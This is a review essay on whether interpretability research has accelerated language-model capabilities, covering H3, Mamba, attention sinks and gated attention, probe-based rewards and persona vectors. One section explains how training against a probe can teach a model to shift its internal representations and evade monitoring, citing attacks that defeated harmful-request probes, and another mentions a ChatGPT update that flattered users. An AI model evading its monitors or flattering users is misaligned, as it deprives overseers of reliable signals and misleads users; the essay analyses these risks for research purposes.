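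The team reported that Hyena matched a GPT-style transformer of about 350 million parameters with roughly 20% less training computation. At 64,000 tokens the Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as FlashAttention, a highly optimised implementation of attention, but below roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens it was slower. In a blog post that March, Poli and colleagues wrote that the work "would not have been possible without" advances in long-sequence models, new ways to set up long convolutions, and research on mechanistic understanding of transformers. People who worry about externalities usually quote only the part about mechanistic understanding.

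### Perfect scores, poor recall

By December 2023 the tests looked inadequate. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models on the same data and found that Hyena, H3 and similar designs still trailed a transformer built to a more modern recipe. They traced 82% of the gap to just 6.4% of the tokens, those that completed a fairly rare pair that had already occurred in the text. An example is the second "worries" in a passage that repeats "Hakuna Matata means no worries". At around 150 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity on these tokens was 5.00 against the transformer's 2.16, while on all the other tokens Hyena was slightly ahead. A transformer with 70 million parameters was better at this kind of recall than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

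Yet Hyena had solved associative recall almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the test, which used a small vocabulary and only one query per sequence, always at the end. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable distances. Hyena's convolution weights depend only on distance, so it must use some capacity for each distance at which a match might occur. The team proved that such a model needs more width for repeated recall as the input gets longer, while attention does not. Their new task, multi-query associative recall, reproduced the gap. Adding attention only where a pair of tokens repeats closed 97.4% of the gap on real text.

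Good scores on a toy task had therefore been weak evidence of the ability it was meant to measure, but researchers were still right to focus on recall.

### Mamba and cheap tests for new designs

The same month, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) identified a related weakness in earlier state space models, which update their memory by the same rule whatever the token is and so cannot skip an "um" and keep a name. The paper illustrated this with the induction task, citing Olsson and colleagues, and with selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore a random number of noise tokens between them. On selective copying, the older S4 layer scored 18.3%, while Hyena and H3, which Dao had also worked on, scored 30.1% and 57.0%.

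Their remedy was to compute parts of the update rule from the current token. In the simplest case it reduces to

gₜ = σ(w·xₜ + b)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the memory h holds 5 and the input x is 9, a gate of 0.1 gives 5.4 and mostly keeps the old value, while a gate of 0.9 gives 8.6 and mostly overwrites it. With this change alone, S4 went from 18.3% to 97.0%. Mamba, the full architecture, learned the induction task on sequences of 256 tokens and then solved it perfectly on sequences of a million. On a set of standard language benchmarks, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, against 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion. Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

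The million-token result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has to remember only one thing. A fixed-size memory will eventually fill up if the text contains enough to recall, which is a good reason to keep some attention layers. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many to keep.

They built six small tasks to test three kinds of recall, selective copying, memorisation and compression. They named Olsson and colleagues' paper as one of their inspirations and also took the idea for the compression task from interpretability research. Each test takes minutes to run. The team screened 21 small designs this way, then trained more than 500 language models of up to 7 billion parameters to see whether the screening had worked. Designs that scored better on the tasks generally had lower perplexity at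 larger scale, although the relationship was noisier between families of architecture than within one. The best mixtures used attention in about 25% of their layers and had up to 20% lower perplexity than competing designs for the same computation.

If it holds up, this result matters more than any single architecture, because a test that needs little compute to predict the results of much larger experiments would shorten every later round of design. But the small models had only two blocks, so the method could not assess designs whose parts interact across many layers. The rankings also changed when the team trained models on raw bytes instead of word pieces.

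A smaller line of work modified the transformer itself. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a change to attention that lets a single layer with a single head do what an induction head does, with only a few extra parameters. The change closely resembles the modification that Olsson and colleagues had made purely as an experiment.

### The 2023 argument about H3

Wache (2023), in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Wache did not expect H3 and Hyena to bring advanced AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Still, the two architectures showed that understanding systems better can advance capabilities as well as safety. Wache considered this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but also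 saw serious downsides to keeping it private, and was unsure which consideration was stronger.

The main sceptical reply was evidently by Lawrence Chan, since the commenter recalls that alarm over H3 on Twitter prompted the discussion with Hobbhahn that led to their joint post. The commenter wrote that designers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none of those advances, as far as they knew, had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or survived scaling. They cited the bitter lesson, which applies to almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks. The exceptions raised in the thread were attention itself, skip connections, better ways of encoding position, and layer normalisation. The commenter also repeated the joint post's caution that one important advance could outweigh many harmless ones, and concluded that H3 should not change anyone's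 view much in either direction.

Another commenter thought the sceptics were applying their standard to only one side, since interpretability had produced as few lasting gains in alignment as in capabilities, and more papers were trying to use it for capabilities. The commenter believed all of those papers relied on Anthropic's exploratory work on transformer circuits, and inferred that broad exploration mostly turns up capability gains because they are easier to find. They advised studying something narrower, such as what models value. A third participant objected that researchers who want a full understanding of networks aren't trying to fix a particular problem with today's models, so it is unfair to judge them by how many alignment methods they have produced.

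The claim that such designs never reach leading models has since become much harder to defend. In March 2024, a researcher who had made that claim wrote that it felt substantially weaker after reading the Mamba paper. But the researcher doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because studying models on toy tasks was not a new idea.

### Hybrids reach a leading model

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) reported the first hybrid to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Most of its layers use linear attention, which, like a state space model, updates a fixed-size memory as it processes text. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the work, then used the same kind of layer in Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it announced on its product site in July 2026 (Kimi, 2026).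 Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that K3 had become the open frontier model.

Three out of four attention layers in Kimi K3 are of this kind, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The remaining quarter use full attention, which is the share Poli and colleagues found best in 2024, though the match does not show that Moonshot got the number from them.

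So Wache's forecast was right about H3 and Hyena, which Mamba soon overtook, but too pessimistic about the wider family. It is less clear how much induction heads influenced K3. Linear attention dates from 2020, two years before Olsson and colleagues' paper, and Fu and colleagues named it as a loose inspiration for H3. The developers of *Olmo Hybrid*, another hybrid released in 2026, also ran synthetic evaluations, but Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* bases the case for the design on benchmark results and expressive power, meaning the range of functions a model can learn. Tests on toy sequences were ordinary practice by then, whatever their origin. Developers of the strongest closed models disclose too little about their architectures for outsiders to tell whether those models use anything similar.

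### Would the designers have found the gap anyway?

The credit to interpretability is explicit in all the main papers from 2022 to 2024. So are the older ideas they drew on.

| Design or test | What it took from induction-head research | What was already there |
|---|---|---|
| H3, by Fu and colleagues | Both tasks, and the reason to think they matter | Associative recall, which they cite to a 2016 paper; linear attention |
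| Hyena, by Poli and colleagues | Harder versions of the same tasks | H3; long convolutions |
| Multi-query recall, by Arora and colleagues | The link between recall and in-context learning | Recall tests from 2014, and models of associative memory from 1969 |
| Mamba, by Gu and Dao | The induction task | Copying tasks; the gates of older recurrent networks |
| Screening tasks, by Poli and colleagues | Part of the inspiration for the set | Earlier recall and copying tasks |

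Judging by the right-hand column, somebody would probably have tested these models on recall before long. Researchers had used such tests on networks with memory for years, and a model that compresses its whole past into a fixed space is an obvious candidate. *Zoology* also shows how to reach the same diagnosis without knowing about circuits. Arora and colleagues looked at where two models' errors on ordinary text differed. They knew about induction heads and may have looked for repeated pairs because of them, but anyone who read through the worst errors could have noticed the pattern.

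Interpretability contributed even less to the remedies. Gu and Dao point out that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of Mamba's selection mechanism. Gu, Dao and their co-authors had already tried a limited version of selection in a state space model in 2020. Gu and Dao say that S4 and its descendants kept the same update rule for every token because that made them fast to compute. Mamba could drop that restriction because its designers found a way to run the new version efficiently on graphics chips.

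H3's results give another reason for doubt. Gated State Spaces, the older design that barely beat chance on the induction task, reached a perplexity of 19.8 once Fu and colleagues gave it two attention layers, compared with 19.6 for the H3 hybrid. A developer who had never heard of induction heads would have got nearly the same result by adding two attention layers to the older model.

The best case for crediting interpretability is that it helped designers choose which test to take seriously. They had dozens of toy tasks to choose from, most of which predict nothing about language. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to expect that this one would, and H3 appeared nine months later. That probably saved some time, but a few months seems more plausible than years. FlashAttention, the most widely adopted work in that period from the laboratory that built H3, came from studying how graphics chips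 move data, not from studying circuits inside models. Hazy Research (2023) reported hearing that OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were already using it.

Kimi K3's reported gains give a rough upper limit on the improvement in training efficiency. Moonshot said that all of K3's changes together, including better data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, a 2.5-fold gain equals 145 days of ordinary progress. Linear attention can account for only part of that gain, and induction heads for only part of linear attention's share. If each share were a quarter (both numbers are invented), induction heads would have contributed nine days. This estimate leaves out the computation saved on long texts, which is the main reason to use linear attention.

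## Attention sinks, from diagnosis to design change

H3 and Hyena never became standard, but a simple fix for another problem with attention reached Intel and Nvidia software within months. That problem is attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention although they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the text, which may be a word like "the" or a marker for the start. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, cites a finding that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

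### Why attention piles up on the first token

An attention head gives every token it can see a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The weights always sum to one, and none of them can be exactly zero. The head then adds up the tokens' values in those proportions. This is awkward for a head with a narrow function, such as copying information from an earlier name, when the text contains no name. Here are the weights for such a head in a text of four tokens, with invented scores:

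| Scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Token 1 scores 4, the rest 0 | 94.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Token 1 scores 4, token 3 is a name and scores 7 | 4.7% | 0.1% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Token 1 deleted, the rest 0 | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With equal scores, the head adds an average of four irrelevant values to the current position. In the second row, the first token takes nearly all the weight. Its value is also close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adopts this zero-value approximation from earlier analyses. When a name does appear, it outweighs the sink and the head works normally. In the last row, software has deleted the first token to save memory, and the weights on the irrelevant tokens jump 19-fold.

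The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts that researchers saw something similar in 2019 in BERT, an older language model. Much of BERT's attention went to full stops and to a marker that separates passages, and the researchers suggested this was a way for an attention head to do nothing.

### StreamingLLM

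In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao was an intern at Meta working on making a model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2024; first released in September 2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158, which is as bad as guessing at random among about 5,000 tokens. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token lowered it to 5.43 but was far too slow for a chatbot.

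The collapse began as soon as the first tokens left the cache. When the team plotted the attention weights of a smaller Llama-2 model, heads above the bottom two layers consistently attended to the first token. To test whether the model depended on the meaning of the opening tokens or on their position, the team replaced the first four with line breaks and kept those in the cache along with the latest 1,020 tokens. Perplexity was 5.60, compared with 5.40 when they kept the original four, so position explained nearly all of the effect.

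Their fix, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens in the cache. It also numbers tokens by their place in the cache instead of their place in the text, so positions stay within the range used in training. It requires no retraining. Perplexity stayed steady over 4 million tokens in four families of models, and generating each token was up to 22 times faster than with recomputation. On a continuous stream of school science questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat got 91.4% right with the fix and 0.1% with only recent tokens cached, compared with 91.3% when given each question separately.

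StreamingLLM does not lengthen the model's memory, because the model can no longer use tokens that have left the cache. The damage from deleting the first tokens, which StreamingLLM repairs, also varies between models. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 when they were deleted.

Intel added StreamingLLM to its software in October 2023, followed by Hugging Face in December and Nvidia in January 2024. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* also recommended that developers train future models with a dedicated sink token. It compared small models of 160 million parameters, one of which was trained with such a token at the start of every text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with the sink token as the only initial token kept in the cache. The ordinary model scored 18.49 with one initial token and needed more of them to come close to 18.01.

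### OpenAI's learned sink term

OpenAI built a sink into the attention formula itself in gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number for each head, b here, in the denominator of the softmax:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. If b is 4, the tokens other than the first get the same weights as in the second and third rows of the table, but no token has to receive the remaining weight. OpenAI cites both the StreamingLLM paper and "off-by-one attention", an earlier proposal by Evan Miller that amounts to fixing b at zero.

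The model card describes the change in only one sentence, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) measures the effect of the same term in a different model. Most of MiMo-V2-Flash's attention layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which cuts the cache to nearly a sixth of its size. Once a text is longer than that, those layers can't use its first token as a sink. In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, the short window lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 57.3 to 54.9. Adding the sink term raised it to 58.3. The term made no difference on a set of school maths problems. Xiaomi says the theory behind sinks is still unsettled.

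*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), however, reports that the term did not clearly or consistently improve perplexity. The first token remained the main sink in some heads, and MiniMax left the term out of its final design.

### The Qwen team's gate

Alibaba's Qwen team changed the output of attention instead. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention layers. The most effective one multiplies each head's output y by numbers that depend on the current token's activations x:

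y′ = y ⊙ σ(Wx)

Here σ is the same function as in Mamba's gates. A gate near zero shuts off the head's output, so the head can do nothing without a sink. The main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token, and 400 billion tokens of training text:

| Gate on the attention output | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
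| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate for each head, many numbers per head | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Separate for each head, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Same for every token | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The version with one number per head adds only 1.6 million parameters. Adding 201 million parameters in extra attention heads helped much less, with a perplexity of 5.953.

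Most of the improvement in the table does not seem to come from removing the sink. The shared gate left 30.1% of attention on the first token and still delivered 85% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. The gate that could not go below 0.5 barely reduced the sink and delivered almost half. Normalising each head's output, with no gate, achieved about two thirds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to two properties of the gate. It adds a nonlinear step between two linear ones that would otherwise collapse into a single, less expressive step, and it filters out information irrelevant to the current token. Losing the sink seems to be a side effect of this filtering.

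The gate also made training more stable. When 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on 1 trillion tokens, a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) made the ordinary model's training fail. The gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08 at the same rate, better than the ordinary model's 7.36 at a lower one. The team suspects that smaller activations are responsible, since very large numbers cause rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers use for training. In the 15-billion-parameter models, the gate cut the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. The gain in quality was modest in the longest run, where perplexity after 3.5 trillion tokens was 6.13 with the gate and 6.18 without.

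The biggest difference was on long texts. The team extended the models' context length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by rescaling how they encode position, with no further training. On a test of long-context abilities, the gated model then scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one 31.7. Before the extension, they had scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, so sinks may do little harm at lengths the model has trained on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on sinks to adjust their attention and cannot adapt those sinks when the position encoding changes, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

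Later studies disagree about whether gates remove sinks completely. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates do remove them if each head has its own gate and the gate depends on the current input. It concludes that a sink is a kind of learned gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating cut the attention on sinks by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left the sinks in the same positions. When the researchers inserted an end-of-text marker elsewhere, it became the strongest sink in 71–99% of tests on gated models.

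The two designs are closer than they look. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that OpenAI's sink term is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention weights by

g = σ(ln Σₖ exp(sₖ) − b)

In the example with b = 4, this gate is 0.05 when there is no name and 0.95 when there is one. It depends only on the head's attention scores, while Qwen's gate can use anything in the current token's activations. That flexibility may improve performance. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes its gate as a sink that varies with the input and says it consistently outperformed a fixed sink.

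### Which 2026 models use them

Gates are common in open-weight models from 2026. StepFun uses them, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says Arcee adopted them to improve the model's comprehension of context. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight designs, lists gated attention for Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, Tencent's Hy4, Poolside's Laguna models and the full-attention layers of Kimi K3. Raschka's *Blog and Notes* adds Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B.

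The learned sink term seems to be rarer. Besides MiMo-V2-Flash, the gallery lists it for a coding model from Recursive. The true number is probably higher, because Xiaomi's later models share MiMo-V2-Flash's backbone, but their gallery entries don't mention the term.

Widespread adoption is weaker evidence of benefit than a controlled comparison at full scale. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Qiu and colleagues tested models of at most 15 billion parameters with contexts of at most 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 is more than 180 times as large as the largest of those models and accepts about a million tokens.

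### Does this count as interpretability?

There is a good case that attention sinks are an example of interpretability speeding up progress. Xiao and colleagues started with a failure they could not explain, looked at the model's internals, and ruled out a rival explanation with an experiment. Their explanation led to a fix for existing models and a prediction about new ones, which held in the 160-million-parameter model. According to MIT Han Lab, other researchers later showed that sinks do not form if the attention formula no longer forces the weights to sum to one. The order of events across the field also fits. Su and colleagues find that papers first exploited sinks, then explained them from 2024, and from 2025 used those explanations to design models without sinks.

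The case against crediting interpretability starts with the project's origin, which MIT Han Lab describes as "a practical engineering problem". The team never traced a circuit. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) did trace one, years after StreamingLLM, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. They found that the sink in GPT-2-style models comes from an interaction between a learned query bias, the first MLP's processing of position information, and the structure of the keys. But models that lacked any one of these parts still formed sinks. A full account of GPT-2's circuit would therefore have explained how one model forms its sink, while the remedy depended on a property of softmax that almost all transformers share.

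The credit for the gate is also mixed. Qiu and colleagues trace their interest to an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a design to see what it contributes. An existing architecture used gates to choose among several versions of an attention head, and it kept much of its advantage even with only one version left, so the gate itself was evidently useful. The team then tried many positions and formulas, and examined the sinks to explain the results. This is close to the trial and error that Olah called a formidable competitor. But a 2023 paper, *Quantizable Transformers*, had already used gates to help heads do nothing, because the extreme activations that accompany sinks make models hard to compress. Qiu and colleagues call it the closest work to theirs.

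StreamingLLM has the clearest link between studying a model's internals and finding a fix, but even there the time saved was probably short. Perplexity rose sharply as soon as the first tokens left the cache. An engineer who saw only that graph could have guessed that keeping those tokens would help, and tested the guess in an afternoon. The attention plots gave a reason to expect the fix to work in other models, and they led to the idea of training with a dedicated sink. It seems plausible that they saved weeks or months on the fix, but the later architecture changes are harder to credit to any one finding.

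How strongly this case supports the claim that interpretability helps capabilities depends on how broadly interpretability is defined. If it includes any study of a model's internals, it has already helped shape the architecture of some of the largest open-weight models. But that definition also includes the plots of activations and gradients that engineers have always made when a training run goes wrong, and would make even if the field of interpretability did not exist. The claim is then true but unsurprising, and a policy of withholding risky interpretability findings would cover a good deal of ordinary debugging. If interpretability includes only the reverse-engineering of computations, almost the only work here that qualifies is the GPT-2 study, which came too late to influence the designs.

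The broad definition of interpretability works for asking whether understanding a network helps people improve it, as it did here. It is too broad for judging the worry about capability externalities, which concerns work meant for safety. Xiao was trying to make chatbots handle longer conversations, and the Qwen team was trying to build better models. Safety researchers could have kept all their findings private without delaying either project much.

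## Using a model's internals to train or edit it

H3 and OpenAI's sink term went into new models, but developers can also use what they find inside a model to change that model. This should be quicker because they don't have to design an architecture or train from scratch. Ordinary training offers them little guidance. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and urge them into impulsive decisions, and the company learned of the problem from user reports. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that OpenAI's training and black-box tests had given it little information about what it was changing inside the model. Goodfire's researchers have since tried using internal signals for training.

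### Features as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for maths and code because a program can check the answer quickly. But a long answer about legal history may contain sixty factual claims, and somebody has to look up each one. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to do the scoring instead. This relies on earlier evidence that models often represent internally whether a claim is doubtful, even when their answers are unreliable if asked about it directly.

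The team, all at Goodfire, worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. The method has five steps:

1. Gemma answers questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the checkable claims, searches the web and labels each claim as supported or hallucinated.
2. Two probes learn to reproduce these labels from Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that it is false.
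3. When that probability is high enough, Gemma gets a separate prompt that asks whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short note to match.
4. Two more probes, which learned from Gemini's grades of such notes, score the note. One handles retractions and the other corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward.

The probes know nothing about style, so the full reward is a product:

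reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores each note's text for legibility and relevance, and the reward is the product of these two scores and the probe's. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.9, 1 and 0.8 would give a reward of 0.72. An off-topic note gets almost nothing, however high the probe's score. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the team also added a constraint that pushes the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

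The probe that estimates falsehood was tested on text the probes had not seen. Given a random false claim and a random true one, it rated the false claim more likely to be false 94% of the time. Its estimates were also well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it rated at 0.7 were false.

### What the 58% consists of

Running together with its probes, the trained model cut hallucinations by 58% compared with the original Gemma. For each flagged claim it wrote 32 notes and used the one that the probes scored highest. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

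| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations | Works without the probes? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10% | Yes |
| Notes placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35% | No |
| Notes retract or correct false claims | 13% | No |

Only the first row is a change that a developer could ship as weights alone. Most of the benefit comes from interrupting the model while it writes. The team also tried interrupting the original Gemma, with no reinforcement learning, and got a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved when the notes stayed out of the answer. So the probes are about as useful for monitoring, which is the older use, as they are for providing training rewards.

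The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. About one in seven flagged claims was true.

The most informative comparison for interpretability involved no training. The original Gemma wrote 256 notes for each hallucination, and the team chose the best one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade its own notes from 1 to 10. The notes chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of the notes that its written grades did not, and a black-box method that relies on those grades would miss it.

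The clearest gain is in cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to grade the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000. The probes did it for about $3,800 of computing, about 90 times less, though Gemini still had to label the examples used to train them. A large company could pay the higher price for a model of this size, so the saving matters more to small laboratories, or to anyone who wants to repeat the training many times with different settings.

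Developers usually replace an expensive grader such as Gemini with a cheaper reward model, a language model trained to imitate the grader, which requires no interpretability. Prasad and colleagues object that a reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many different ways, some of which produce rewards that are easy to game. They argue that a small probe on features Gemma already has can go wrong in far fewer ways. That is a reasonable argument for probes, but the 90-fold figure compares them with Gemini, and the saving over a reward model would be smaller.

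The team looked for side effects and found few. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer against the original's 63.6, so it had not learned to avoid hallucinations by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU. But the team's test setup gave the original Gemma only 23.3 on a set of maths problems where Google reports 83.8. Since the setup missed so much of what the model could do, it may also have missed some damage from the training. Another weakness is that Gemini both labelled the training examples and graded the final results, which is why the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

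A model that hallucinates less is both safer and a better product. The same is true of the team's next plans, which include reducing sycophancy and shortening a model's reasoning without making its answers worse. Shorter reasoning would save computing on every query.

### Training on a signal can spoil it

Many safety researchers dislike this kind of training because they want to use probes to monitor deployed models, and a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it.

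Suppose a model has three neurons and a probe detects doubt by reading only the first. A false claim produces activations of [0.9, 0.1, 0.2], so the probe scores it 0.9, and training rewards low scores. The model can lower its score by no longer making the claim, or by still making it but with activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0.2]. In the latter case, the doubt has moved to the second neuron, where later layers can learn to use it, and the probe's score is only 0.1. Training rewards both changes equally, but after the latter the model hallucinates as much as before and the probe no longer detects it.

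This would be a setback for detecting hallucinations, but people could still look up the claims. It would be much worse for deception, where the probe might be the only warning.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues showed that activations can move in this way, in 2024 work that Goodfire's team cites for the objection. They searched for inputs that would get a harmful answer out of a model without alerting the probes. Against probes for harmful requests, their attacks often cut detection from 100% to zero and still got the harmful answer 90% of the time. The fear is that reinforcement learning would carry out the same search without anyone intending it.

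Prasad and colleagues address this objection by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the notes the trained model writes, and only the copy's activations count towards the reward. If the trained model comes to represent doubt in a different neuron, the copy and the reward are unaffected. The trained model could still write text that misleads the copy, such as a confident correction with an invented date. The checks on legibility and relevance would stop gibberish but not a false correction of this kind.

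The results so far favour the reply. Gemini's web searches showed that the share of successful notes increased for most of the training. If the model had mainly been learning to fool the probes, the rewards should have risen without the notes getting better. The team also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations to pick the best of 32 notes. The picks were about as good as those made with the frozen copy, so the probes still worked on the model they had been used to train.

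That second test used a single training run, and the whole experiment lasted only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model in this case than evading the probe, but they accept that more training might change this. The probes that detect hallucinations also worked on the trained model, but this is weaker evidence because those probes never supplied the reward.

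A more basic limit is that the frozen copy sees only the finished text. It can judge a false date because the date is in the text, but whether the writer meant to deceive depends on the model that wrote it, and the copy may contain no trace of that intent. To train against deceptive intent, developers would probably have to use the trained model's own activations, and then the objection applies in full. Goodfire's experiment is good evidence that the method is safe enough for factual errors, but much weaker evidence about the cases that worry safety researchers most.

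### Persona vectors

Researchers can also use an internal signal without rewarding the model for changing it. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as a mechanistic counterpart to choosing the model's training data, the usual way of shaping its character.

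The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Another language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, along with questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two groups:

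v = mean(with the trait) − mean(without it)

If the averages over three neurons are [0.7, 0.2, 0.5] for flattering answers and [0.1, 0.2, 0.3] for candid ones, v is [0.6, 0, 0.2]. The vector scores new activations for flattery the same way as the cat probe. An answer with activations of [0.8, 0.3, 0.4] scores 0.56. Subtracting v leaves [0.2, 0.3, 0.2], which scores 0.16, and the model should become less flattering. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five scales psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and showed that they can be combined by simple arithmetic.

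Anthropic's experiments focused on three unwanted traits, which it called evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models further on many small datasets. Some datasets displayed one of the traits openly, while others contained only mistakes, such as wrong solutions to maths problems, but could still change a model's character. After each run, the researchers measured how far the activations had moved along each persona vector and had another model rate the behaviour. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. Movement along the vector for a different trait correlated less strongly with the behaviour.

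This suggests a way to check training data before training on it. For each example, the developer compares the score of the dataset's answer with the score of the answer the model would have given itself. If the dataset's answers average 0.5 for sycophancy and the model's own average 0.1, training will probably make the model more sycophantic. On real chat logs, the method flagged some examples that a human reader or a language model judge might not have objected to. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, scored high on sycophancy.

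Developers who want to keep the data can limit the damage in two ways. They can subtract the vector whenever the finished model runs, which reduces the trait but can also make the model worse at other things. Or they can add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. The added vector strengthens the trait temporarily, but if it already supplies what the data would otherwise teach, training builds less of the trait into the weights. In Anthropic's tests, adding the vector during training preserved the models' MMLU scores better than subtracting it later.

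The objection that training can spoil a signal is weaker here, because neither method rewards the model for a low score. Filtering uses the vector once, before training begins. But data that looks harmless along one direction might still teach the same trait through another, and a developer who repeatedly filtered, trained and adjusted the filter would gradually select for such data.

Persona vectors could save a developer a whole training run each time they catch a bad dataset before training. They would be most useful in cases like the ChatGPT update, where the fault was discovered only after release. But the models tested, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, are much smaller than ChatGPT's. A developer can also find bad data without any knowledge of internals, by training a small model on it and checking how the model behaves.

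Goodfire has worked on the same problem in the opposite direction, starting with the behaviour and looking for the data behind it. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit institute that publishes its models' weights, training data and code, described Goodfire's project on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted changes to individual examples and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. Few outsiders could do this with a closed model, because they wouldn't have the training examples.

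### Editing weights directly

In November 2026, an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seemed to go further than any of this by improving a model without training it. *Like gene editing for neural networks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, although Astra had changed only about 0.016% of the weights.

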